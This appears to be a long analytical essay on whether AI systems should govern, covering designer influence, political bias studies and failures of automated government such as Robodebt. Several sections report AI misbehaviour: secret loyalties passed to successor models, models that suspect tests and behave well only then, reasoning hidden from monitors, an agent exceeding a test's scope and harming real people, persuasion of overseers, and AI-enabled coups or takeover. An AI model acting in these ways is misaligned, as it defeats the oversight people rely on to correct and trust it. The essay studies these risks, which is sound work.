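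The results are still a good reason for governments to consult AI systems about policy. A system that can search billions of tax schedules, or find a compromise that most players prefer, may suggest something no party has considered, and a legislature loses little by rejecting the suggestion.

Evidence for giving an AI system more authority would have to come from real policy. For example, a system could publish forecasts of how much each tax bill would raise and who would bear the cost, before the legislature voted. After several years, anyone could compare its errors with those of the official budget office. A good record would justify relying on the system's forecasts, and perhaps letting it make technical adjustments within limits set by law. It would not show which bills the legislature should pass.

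## The power of designers and the difficulty of checking an AI's aims

A common objection to rule by AI is that it would be rule by whoever trained the system. Wiener gave an early version of this objection in 1950. It applies even if the designers have good intentions. A company that wanted to build a fair tax authority would still have to decide what fairness meant, and millions of people who had no part in that decision would pay the resulting taxes.

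### Where designers' choices enter

Designers make their first choices when they collect data. A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and its designers decide which websites, books and languages to include. A model trained on far more text about American taxes than about Nepalese taxes may default to American assumptions.

At this stage a model can continue a socialist's speech or a libertarian's, so designers train it further to answer in a particular way. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, describes how Anthropic has done this with a written list of principles, which the company calls a constitution:

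1. Researchers send the model requests that tend to produce harmful answers, such as a request for help in getting into a neighbour's wifi network.
2. The model criticises its own answer by reference to one of the principles and rewrites it, and the researchers train it on the rewritten answers.
3. The model then writes pairs of answers, and an AI model picks the one that fits the principles better.
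4. The researchers use these choices to train another model to score answers, and the first model learns by trial and error to earn high scores.

People write the principles but don't have to judge each answer. The list that Abiri examined dates from 2023 and drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules from a rival laboratory, DeepMind. Anthropic's staff also tried different wordings and kept the ones that made the model behave as they wanted. The company admitted its position was awkward: "after all, we wrote the constitution ourselves." In January 2026 it replaced the list with a much longer document that explains its reasons, but its staff were again the main authors.

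A company can also change a system after people have come to rely on it. Many chatbots receive hidden instructions before each conversation, and adding a sentence to those instructions can change their answers within minutes. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had changed the instructions without permission. Users noticed because the replies were absurd. They would have been much less likely to notice a change that made a tax authority's AI system slightly more lenient toward car makers.

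Finally, designers can switch a system off or refuse to supply it. Anthropic, for example, does not sell to companies based in China. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a reply to a critic in which Amodei lists this policy among the company's costly safety decisions. The policy may well be sensible, but it shows that a government running its tax office on a foreign company's AI could lose the system because of a decision in another country. The government could guard against this by keeping its own copy of the model, although the copy would still have whatever aims the company had trained into it.

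Designers may also come to control less of the process. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was answering, had complained that Claude now leads 26 percent of AI development tasks at Anthropic. Amodei called this ordinary business. But if an AI system helps train its successor, it may pass on flaws that nobody chose.

### Principles written by the public

Abiri thinks privately written principles leave two problems. Citizens can read the principles but still cannot find out why the system rejected a particular application. A company that drafts the principles alone also asks everyone else to trust it with political choices, whereas laws get much of their authority from a community that has argued about them.

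Abiri therefore wants the public in each country to write the constitution, through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. The law would require or strongly encourage developers to train all the most capable models on this constitution, whether a ministry or a company used them. Special AI courts would rule on disputed cases, and developers would use the rulings as examples in later training.

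Anthropic tried a small version of this in 2023, when about 1,000 Americans voted on principles and proposed their own. The resulting list emphasized objectivity and accessibility more than the company's list, and it included only statements supported across different groups of participants. The groups disagreed about whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights and whether it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, so the final text took no position on either. Leaving this open is sensible for a chatbot, but an AI tax authority would face the question in every budget. If its constitution contained no answer, the answer would come from the training data or the company's staff.

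If the public wrote the constitution, citizens rather than engineers would state the AI's aims, and courts would help interpret vague passages. But the company would still train the system, and nobody could tell from reading the constitution whether the system followed it. A single constitution for every model could also narrow political debate. An opposition party seeking help to attack the official idea of fairness might find that every capable system had been trained to favour that idea. A country could avoid this by applying the constitution only to systems with official authority. Abiri wants it to cover private systems too because they influence what people read and hear, but that influence is also a reason to let them differ.

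### Political leanings in language models

Most studies of political bias in existing models have found that the models lean left. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reviews several large studies. In 2024 David Rozado gave eleven political tests to 24 models, and most gave left-of-centre answers. Yang and colleagues asked 43 models about that year's American presidential race, and 76 percent leaned towards the Democrats. In 2025 the software company Promptfoo tested leading models on 2,500 political statements and placed all of them left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 the closest to neutral.

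Such results partly depend on how researchers ask the questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) used the Political Compass, a test that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. The researchers gave it to eight models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. On average, most models came out as left-wing and libertarian, but changing the instructions, language or answer format significantly affected their scores.

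Questions from real politics are a better guide to how a model would govern. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' votes with those of political parties. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the records came from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The models were again left-leaning or centrist and showed a clear bias against right-wing conservative parties.

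Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found a different result in Switzerland. On Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, the models' answers matched a party's less closely the further right the party stood, with an average correlation of −0.77. On real referendums, their answers were closest to the positions of Die Mitte and the FDP, two parties near the centre, rather than those of the Social Democrats or the Greens. Two models answered no on 83 to 94 percent of the referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. This is also a bias, since it favours people who like things as they are.

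Barmettler also asked the same questions in different languages. GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers 98 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a model from the French company Mistral. If a system as inconsistent as Mistral's ran the Swiss tax office, people might owe different amounts depending on whether they wrote in French or German.

The choice of supplier could matter too. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) asked four models for neutral summaries of news reports on 1,018 political events, and compared the summaries with coverage from the left and the right. Google's Gemini tended to be further right than the other models, while GPT leaned slightly to the left.

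Researchers disagree about where AI models' political leanings come from. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) suggests that online text, especially from Western societies, tilts towards progressive views. But Rozado found no clear lean in models that had only learned to predict text, which points to later training instead, though these models' answers were often incoherent. Rozado also moved a model to a chosen political position with a modest amount of extra training. So even if today's leanings are accidental, a company or a minister who wanted a particular leaning could probably produce it.

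### A small group using AI to seize power

A designer with larger ambitions might want control of the state. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Every ruler so far has needed many other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and civil servants can leak or ignore an illegal order. A ruler who replaced them with AI systems would need far fewer people to cooperate.

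AI could enable a coup in several ways. Leaders could openly make an AI workforce loyal to themselves instead of to the law. Designers could give a system a secret loyalty that tests failed to detect, and the system might pass it on to later systems it helped train. Or a handful of people could keep the best systems for planning, weapons development and hacking to themselves. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for secret loyalties and sharing access to the strongest systems more widely.

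Delegation would make a coup easier, because the AI system would already hold the power that the plotters wanted. If the system were also secretly loyal to one group, it could favor that group through a series of lawful decisions, and there might be no visible sign of a coup.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the assumptions behind such scenarios. They argue that intelligence is not the same as power, and expect AI to spread through important institutions over decades, which would give laws and safeguards time to adapt. AI's later successes in mathematics do not refute this, because re-equipping an army takes much longer than proving a theorem with AI. But plotters would need AI to transform only a few critical institutions, not the whole economy.

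Another objection is that an AI system able to capture a country for a group of plotters might keep power for itself. A system that handed power to the plotters would have to be remarkably well aligned with them, so people who doubt that anyone can align such a system tend to worry more about the AI than about the plotters. The objection may discourage careful plotters, but it does little to protect everyone else, because plotters who wrongly trusted their system would remove the human checks on it and give it a better chance to take power.

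Good intentions at the leading AI companies do not solve the problem. Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* borrows a distinction from Alexander's earlier essays between symmetric weapons such as violence, which work as well for bad people as for good ones, and asymmetric weapons such as logical argument, which work better for people who are right. By that test, exclusive control of the strongest AI is a symmetric weapon, and limits on what any company can do with it are worth more than trust in a particular company.

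### States that no longer need their citizens

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems did most of this work more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to serve people, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

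Suppose a state raises 80 percent of its revenue by taxing wages and workers' purchases, and 20 percent by taxing company profits. If most workers strike or emigrate, the state goes bankrupt. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and 90 percent of revenue comes from a few companies that own data centres. People can still vote, but the government risks little revenue by ignoring them, and it may be unable to pay its bills if it offends the companies. The companies can also spend their wealth on lobbying and on media that make this seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue and often neglect their citizens.

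The comparison with oil is weaker than it looks. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. In a 2011 paper, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over long periods and did not find that dependence on oil and minerals made them less democratic. Pensioners are another counterexample, because few states need their labour, yet politicians court them for their votes. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and no democracy has yet had a population that it hardly needed.

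Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a different criticism of the paper on the forum LessWrong. Greenblatt doubted that people would lose power in this way if individual AI systems reliably did what their designers intended at little extra cost, and was more worried about small groups seizing power. Citizens with loyal and very capable AI advisers could see what was happening and act before they lost their influence. This is a good answer to the danger that people would fail to notice, but it is less convincing where everyone notices and anyone who acts alone would lose out. For example, a country that taxed its data centres heavily might lose them to its neighbours.

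This danger could make a revocable mandate a weaker protection against domination. Even with the legal right to end an AI system's mandate, a legislature might hesitate to do so if the system's work paid for nearly all public services.

### What outsiders have learned about an AI's aims

Advocates of handover usually assume that people could establish an AI system's aims before giving it power. Some of the most detailed public evidence on whether this is possible concerns Anthropic's models. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that it would very probably have noticed any severe misalignment that affected their behaviour everywhere. It also argued that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder problems. It acknowledged as a limitation that the models might recognise tests more often than it believed.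 The report includes Claude's review of the assessment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

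In 2025, METR had similarly agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the older models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. This kind of reassurance cannot support handover, because a system fit to run a country would have to be very capable.

Citizens would also see less of the evidence than the reviewers. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was about the speed of research rather than alignment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. That motive is reasonable, but voters deciding whether to hand over power could not check evidence withheld for the same reason. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might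 try to escape human control. Companies publish alignment test scores, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training has improved a model's aims or only taught it to pass the tests.

One incident shows how a model's stated values can differ from its conduct. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI replayed the main scenario and reported in October that the model was no less likely to attack when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be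 harmful. The conditions were unusual, and the model took no such actions in most runs, but the incident shows why interviewing an AI about its moral views would be a poor way to judge whether it should govern.

### When a model suspects a test

Tests of an AI system are most informative when the system does not detect them. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that leading models can increasingly tell a test from real use, and that some reason about how to respond. A model might hide its abilities or seem more cooperative than it is. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could behave well during testing and differently after release.

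AI models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. When UK AISI ran alignment tests on an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in a test (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The institute also found that recent models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

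Passing a test is weaker evidence of good aims when a system with bad aims is likely to suspect that it is being tested. Suppose people think there is an 80 percent chance that a system has good aims. A system with good aims always passes a certain test, while one with bad aims passes only 10 percent of the time if it doesn't suspect a test. If such a system never suspects a test, a pass raises the chance of good aims to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 98 percent. Now suppose that a system with bad aims suspects a test 96 percent of the time and always behaves well when it does. It then passes 96.4 percent of the time, and a pass raises the chance of good aims only from 80 to 81 percent, below the 90 percent threshold in the earlier illustration of an irreversible delegation.

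If the system's suspicions came and went at random, repeating the test would help, because the system would have only about a 3 percent chance of passing 100 tests in a row. But suspicions seem to depend on the situation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that another model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts. It did so more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or acting with great independence, where people most need to know how an AI government would behave.

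A model that suspects it is being tested may have nothing to hide. An honest official would also notice an inspector, but would act the same way after the inspector left. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or examine a model's internal workings to see what it represents as true. They can also watch it closely in real use, starting with small tasks, which would produce better evidence than any examination. But a system that wanted more authority would have a reason to behave well until it got it.

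### Whether alignment training carries over

An AI government would face situations that nobody foresaw during its training, so its designers would need to know whether good behaviour in familiar cases carries over to unfamiliar ones.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that good behaviour learned in one kind of situation sometimes carries over to another. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. When the models themselves faced fictional dilemmas in a test, misbehaviour fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from resisting temptation. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped. Training on cases much like those in the test improved test scores but not results on separate audits. This suggests that teaching a model reasons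 works better than drilling it on examples, and that a good score can be misleading if a company has trained for the test.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic. In a December 2026 update on the team's priorities, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some methods carry over further than others. Even their best results came from tests on older models, none of which was governing a country.

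Success with current models may not settle the question either. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned" and would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what an average person would want. A supporter of handover might cite this, but evhub remains very worried about future systems, which may learn in different ways and take on work that people cannot easily check.

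### Whether an AI could talk its overseers round

Human control over an AI system is worth less if the system can change what people want. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how easily a system could do this.

In June, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at UK AISI and the University of Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is especially striking because giving away money is a bigger commitment than changing an answer on a questionnaire.

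*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, reports an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. But a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinion by 21 points.

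The 21 points largely reconcile the two studies. AI can be very persuasive when someone sets out to discuss a subject with it, and much less so when it has to slip its arguments into conversations about something else. The second finding is reassuring about secret manipulation by everyday chatbots, but less so about an AI government, which could talk openly with every citizen. Those conversations would also have a legitimate purpose, since people who want governments to give reasons would presumably welcome an official who patiently explained the tax code to each taxpayer.

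Designers can strongly influence how persuasive a system is. In an earlier experiment with almost 77,000 people in Britain, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training could make a model up to 51 percent more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27 percent more. Both mattered more than making the model larger. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. About two-fifths of a conversation's persuasive effect remained a month later.

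A country could let rival AI systems argue the other side, as opposition parties do. This might cancel out much of the system's influence if the rivals were equally persuasive and people listened to both sides. Such debate would be harder to arrange for the officials who could switch the system off. The system would need to convince only a few of them, and they might spend hours a week discussing policy with it. A legislature could reduce the risk by rotating these officials often and giving some of the shutdown votes to people who had never worked with the system.

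## What happened where governments automated decisions

Most of the software governments have used to make decisions was too simple to persuade anyone, and officials could have switched it off at any time. In the two best-documented failures, in Australia and the Netherlands, officials kept the software running for years while people who had done nothing wrong went into debt.

### Robodebt

Australia pays many welfare benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. The tax office holds income figures for longer periods, often a whole year. From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services compared its own records with the tax office's to find people it had overpaid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme had several official names, but Australians came to call it Robodebt.

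The department had compared these records for years, but had treated a discrepancy only as a reason to open a file. According to the official inquiry, as reprinted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact figures. Under Robodebt, the tax data became the main source of information about earnings. If recipients did not reply or could not explain the difference, the department divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights under review and recalculated the benefit, according to extracts from the inquiry's report published by Self-Employed Australia.

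Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then stops work and claims benefit for the other 13. The student correctly reports no income while on benefit. The tax office's figure for the year is $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the calculation shows an overpayment of $200 for each fortnight on benefit, and the department demands $2,600 that the student does not owe.

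Income averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but few people on benefits do. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially likely to get false debts because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. When he noticed the problem in 2017, his reaction was "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

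No law authorised the averaging method. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that it would not comply with the Social Security Act unless parliament changed the Act, but the 2015 cabinet proposal omitted this advice. Officials could cancel a debt and recipients could dispute one, but recipients often needed payslips several years old to do so. They could also appeal to a tribunal. As Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out, tribunal members rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the scheme continued. Each decision settled only one person's debt. The tribunal did not publish these decisions and the department did not appeal against them, so no higher court ruled on the method.

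Lawyers eventually brought a test case in the Federal Court on behalf of Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, and the judge ordered, with both sides' consent, that such calculations could not establish a debt. In 2021 the same court approved a class action settlement and called the affair "a massive failure of public administration". Its summary of the judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, records that the government had promised to withdraw about A$1.76 billion in debts and refund about A$751 million to 381,000 people.

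The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an example of Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, found in July 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. In her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called it a "patently unreliable methodology" and was struck by how little interest officials had shown in whether the scheme was legal. Her witnesses included mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

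The investigations and compensation took longer than the scheme had lasted. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not publish *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), its investigation of six people Holmes had referred to it, until March 2026. In June a judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, and The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion.

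Robodebt used no AI, and its software calculated correctly. The mistake was the instruction to average income, which people chose after others had told them it was unlawful. A more intelligent system might also have spotted the mistake, but a lack of intelligence was not why the scheme continued.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays working parents an allowance towards childcare, and parents pay part of the cost themselves. For years, parents who could not document their full contribution had to repay the entire allowance, so a family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €500 owed the full €10,000. The Dutch childcare scandal also involved a system that learned from data, and many accounts blame that system for the whole disaster.

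From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications to check. The model had learned from past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. It scored each new application, and staff examined those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related violations. According to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the staff who checked a high-scoring application received no explanation of the score.

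The model selected families for checks, but the repayment rule determined how much they owed. Suppose the model selected 100 families who had received €1 million in total, and each had a €500 gap in its paperwork. They would owe the full €1 million under the all-or-nothing rule, but only €50,000 under a proportionate one. Choosing families at random would have spread the harm more fairly between nationalities without reducing it. A more accurate model might have increased the harm by finding more families with small gaps.

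Officials also ruined families without using the model. In 2014 an anti-fraud team stopped the allowances of a few hundred families because it suspected the agency that arranged their childcare of fraud. Officials refused many parents payment plans on the grounds that the parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

Parents could appeal, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. In October 2019 it decided that the law had permitted smaller repayments. So the harshness came partly from the statute and partly from how officials and judges had read it.

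One family's lawyer, the national ombudsman, two journalists and a few members of parliament gradually exposed the affair. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The government resigned the following month. By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

### Clearing criminal records in Pennsylvania

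Automation can also give people what they are already legally entitled to. Many American states let people with old or minor criminal records ask a court to hide those records from employers and landlords, but few people ask. In a 2020 study of Michigan, the law professors J. J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found that only 6.5 percent of eligible people had their records hidden within five years of qualifying. The procedure was slow and confusing, and many people had never heard of it.

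Pennsylvania's Clean Slate Act of 2018 removed the need to apply to have certain criminal records sealed. Since June 2019, software has searched court records for cases that qualify under the statute, such as charges that did not lead to a conviction and certain minor offences followed by ten years without another. The state police check the list against their own records and can object, and then a judge signs an order covering the whole batch. A prosecutor can ask a court to undo a mistaken order. Police and courts can still see the sealed records.

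In the first year the courts sealed more than 30 million offences, for over a million people. Doing this one petition at a time would have taken an enormous number of lawyers. The main problem was in the statute, which excluded anyone who still owed court fines or fees. The search showed how many otherwise eligible cases this excluded, and in 2020 the legislature dropped most of this payment requirement. Private background-check companies may still hold old copies of sealed records, which makes sealing less effective in practice.

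Clean Slate and Robodebt both compared large sets of records by simple rules, but Pennsylvania's software used the facts that the statute made relevant, while Australia's relied on guesses about them. Someone whom Pennsylvania's search missed was no worse off than before and could still apply to have their record sealed, whereas someone whom Robodebt wrongly selected received a bill. Sealing a record by mistake can also do harm, since an employer may have good reason to want the information, but prosecutors have the means and the motive to challenge such mistakes.

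### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI system a formal title. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI avatar, as a member of his government. Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025) reported that Diella would make all decisions on public tenders and that the tenders would be completely free of corruption. Diella was previously a virtual assistant on the government's website, where it helped issue 36,600 documents.

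A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, but the list of ministers did not include Diella. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found no evidence a month later that Diella was making any decisions, and *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) still described it as a chatbot the following February. Shehu's article is about the actor Anila Bisha, who had licensed her face and voice for the website's assistant and sued when they were used for the virtual minister. The government denies any wrongdoing.

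Thirty-nine opposition members of Albania's parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two decrees that mentioned Diella, the virtual minister created with AI. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry with no basis in law. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up...* reports their wider concern about giving public tasks to a mechanism that cannot take responsibility for its choices.

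The court rejected the request on October 8, 2026. In its announcement, published in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), the court declared that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. It then considered three possible grounds for reviewing the decrees and found that none applied. The wording about Diella affected only the prime minister and laid down no general rule, the members of parliament were not a party to any dispute between branches of government, and there was no actual office-holder whose appointment the court could examine.

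The court's full reasoning followed on November 9. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as a program for processing data in public tenders, with no legal capacity or rights of its own, so the rules on who may be a minister did not apply to it. The decrees survived because, in law, they had not appointed anyone. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down. The ruling would be a serious obstacle to a government that wanted to give an AI system real authority under the present constitution.

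Diella still appears in public as a minister. In a video message in November 2026, it presented a new model of centralised purchasing. Rama said at the launch that work could now begin on a new electronic system in which Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers and supervise technical specifications and the evaluation of bids. The government's summary, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, adds that humans will still make the decisions. Diella would therefore have only an advisory role, much smaller than the one promised in 2025.

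Rama also said contracts awarded without competition had fallen from 31 percent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent the previous year. If his figures are right, nearly all of that decline came before Diella was used in tenders.

An AI minister would also depend on the people who ran it. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the state agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks. The investigation was continuing in August 2026, and the contracts involved did not include Diella's development.

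### AI candidates and party leaders

A few people have asked voters to elect an AI system. None has come close to winning.

| Candidate | Election | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michihito Matsuda, as an "AI mayor" | Mayor of Tama, Japan, 2018 | 4,013 votes, third of three |
| Steve Endacott, as "AI Steve" | UK Parliament, Brighton Pavilion, 2024 | 179 votes, last |
| Victor Miller, for the chatbot VIC | Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, 2024 primary | 327 votes, eliminated |

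In each case the legal candidate was a human. Endacott proposed to have an AI system discuss policy with constituents and then to vote in Parliament as it instructed. Miller promised to let VIC make all the mayor's decisions. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter could stand for office, which ruled out a chatbot, but local officials left Miller on the ballot. OpenAI then cut off VIC's access to its model under its ban on political campaigning. Miller had to find another way to run the bot, and a mayor in office could lose access to a supplier's model in the same way.

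Even if Endacott had won, the system would have gained very little legal authority. British members of Parliament are free to vote as they choose, so nobody could have forced him to follow its output. His constituents would have had to trust him to do so.

Party leadership is easier to hand over to an AI, since a party can largely organise itself as it likes. In September 2025 Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party that had just failed to win any seats in two elections, announced that an AI would be its leader. Koki Okumura, the doctoral student who had won the leadership contest, would act as the AI's assistant. The AI was to help with tasks such as dividing the party's resources, and would not tell members what to think.

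Takahiro Anno, a Japanese software engineer who offered AI as a way to listen to voters, did far better. He ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 as the candidate himself, with an AI version of him answering the public's questions. He came fifth with about 155,000 votes, and the next year he won a seat in the upper house of parliament. The campaigns differ in so many ways that the comparison is weak evidence of how voters regard AI.

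### Letting AI draft the law

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to write new laws and propose changes to existing ones. A new Regulatory Intelligence Office would link federal and local laws with court judgments and data on public services, so that the system could track a law's effects and suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking 70 percent faster. It also announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as a non-voting adviser from January 2026.

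Using AI to draft bills faster is useful if someone can still reject the drafts. The UAE's rulers can overrule the AI, but most residents can overrule neither the AI nor the rulers. The Federal National Council may discuss bills and recommend changes, but it cannot block them. Only half its members are elected, and the authorities choose who may vote.

An elected body can also pass an AI's draft without realising it. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for a law to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and he revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The council's president at first called this a dangerous precedent, then changed his mind. The law was short enough for any councillor to understand, but whoever drafts a 900-page tax bill makes hundreds of small choices that few legislators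 will ever read. This is already true when civil servants and lobbyists write bills, and AI could help legislators find those choices as well as hide them.

### What European law forbids

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has given explicit consent, or if a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. For contracts and consent, the regulation expressly guarantees people the right to have a human intervene, to put their case and to contest the decision.

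An agency could try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to answer for the score, because the bank could not explain it and SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision.

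In February 2025 the court ruled on what such companies must explain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how the system had actually used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might help. Lazar thinks citizens need to know something similar about the decisions that bind them.

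Article 22 would have been a strong argument against a system like Robodebt, where a calculation could produce a debt without anyone looking at the file. It would have helped the Dutch parents much less, because a person who carefully applied the all-or-nothing rule would still have demanded the whole €10,000. Article 22 protects individuals against decisions about them, so it doesn't cover the larger delegations that supporters of AI rule have in mind. An AI system that set everyone's tax rates, for example, would largely fall outside it.

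### What a human reviewer adds

Reviewers help only if they can tell the machine's mistakes from its correct decisions. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. A reviewer who reverses a fifth of the wrong decisions and 1 percent of the right ones corrects 100 mistakes but adds 95, leaving 495. If the reviewer reverses four-fifths of the wrong decisions and still 1 percent of the right ones, 195 mistakes remain.

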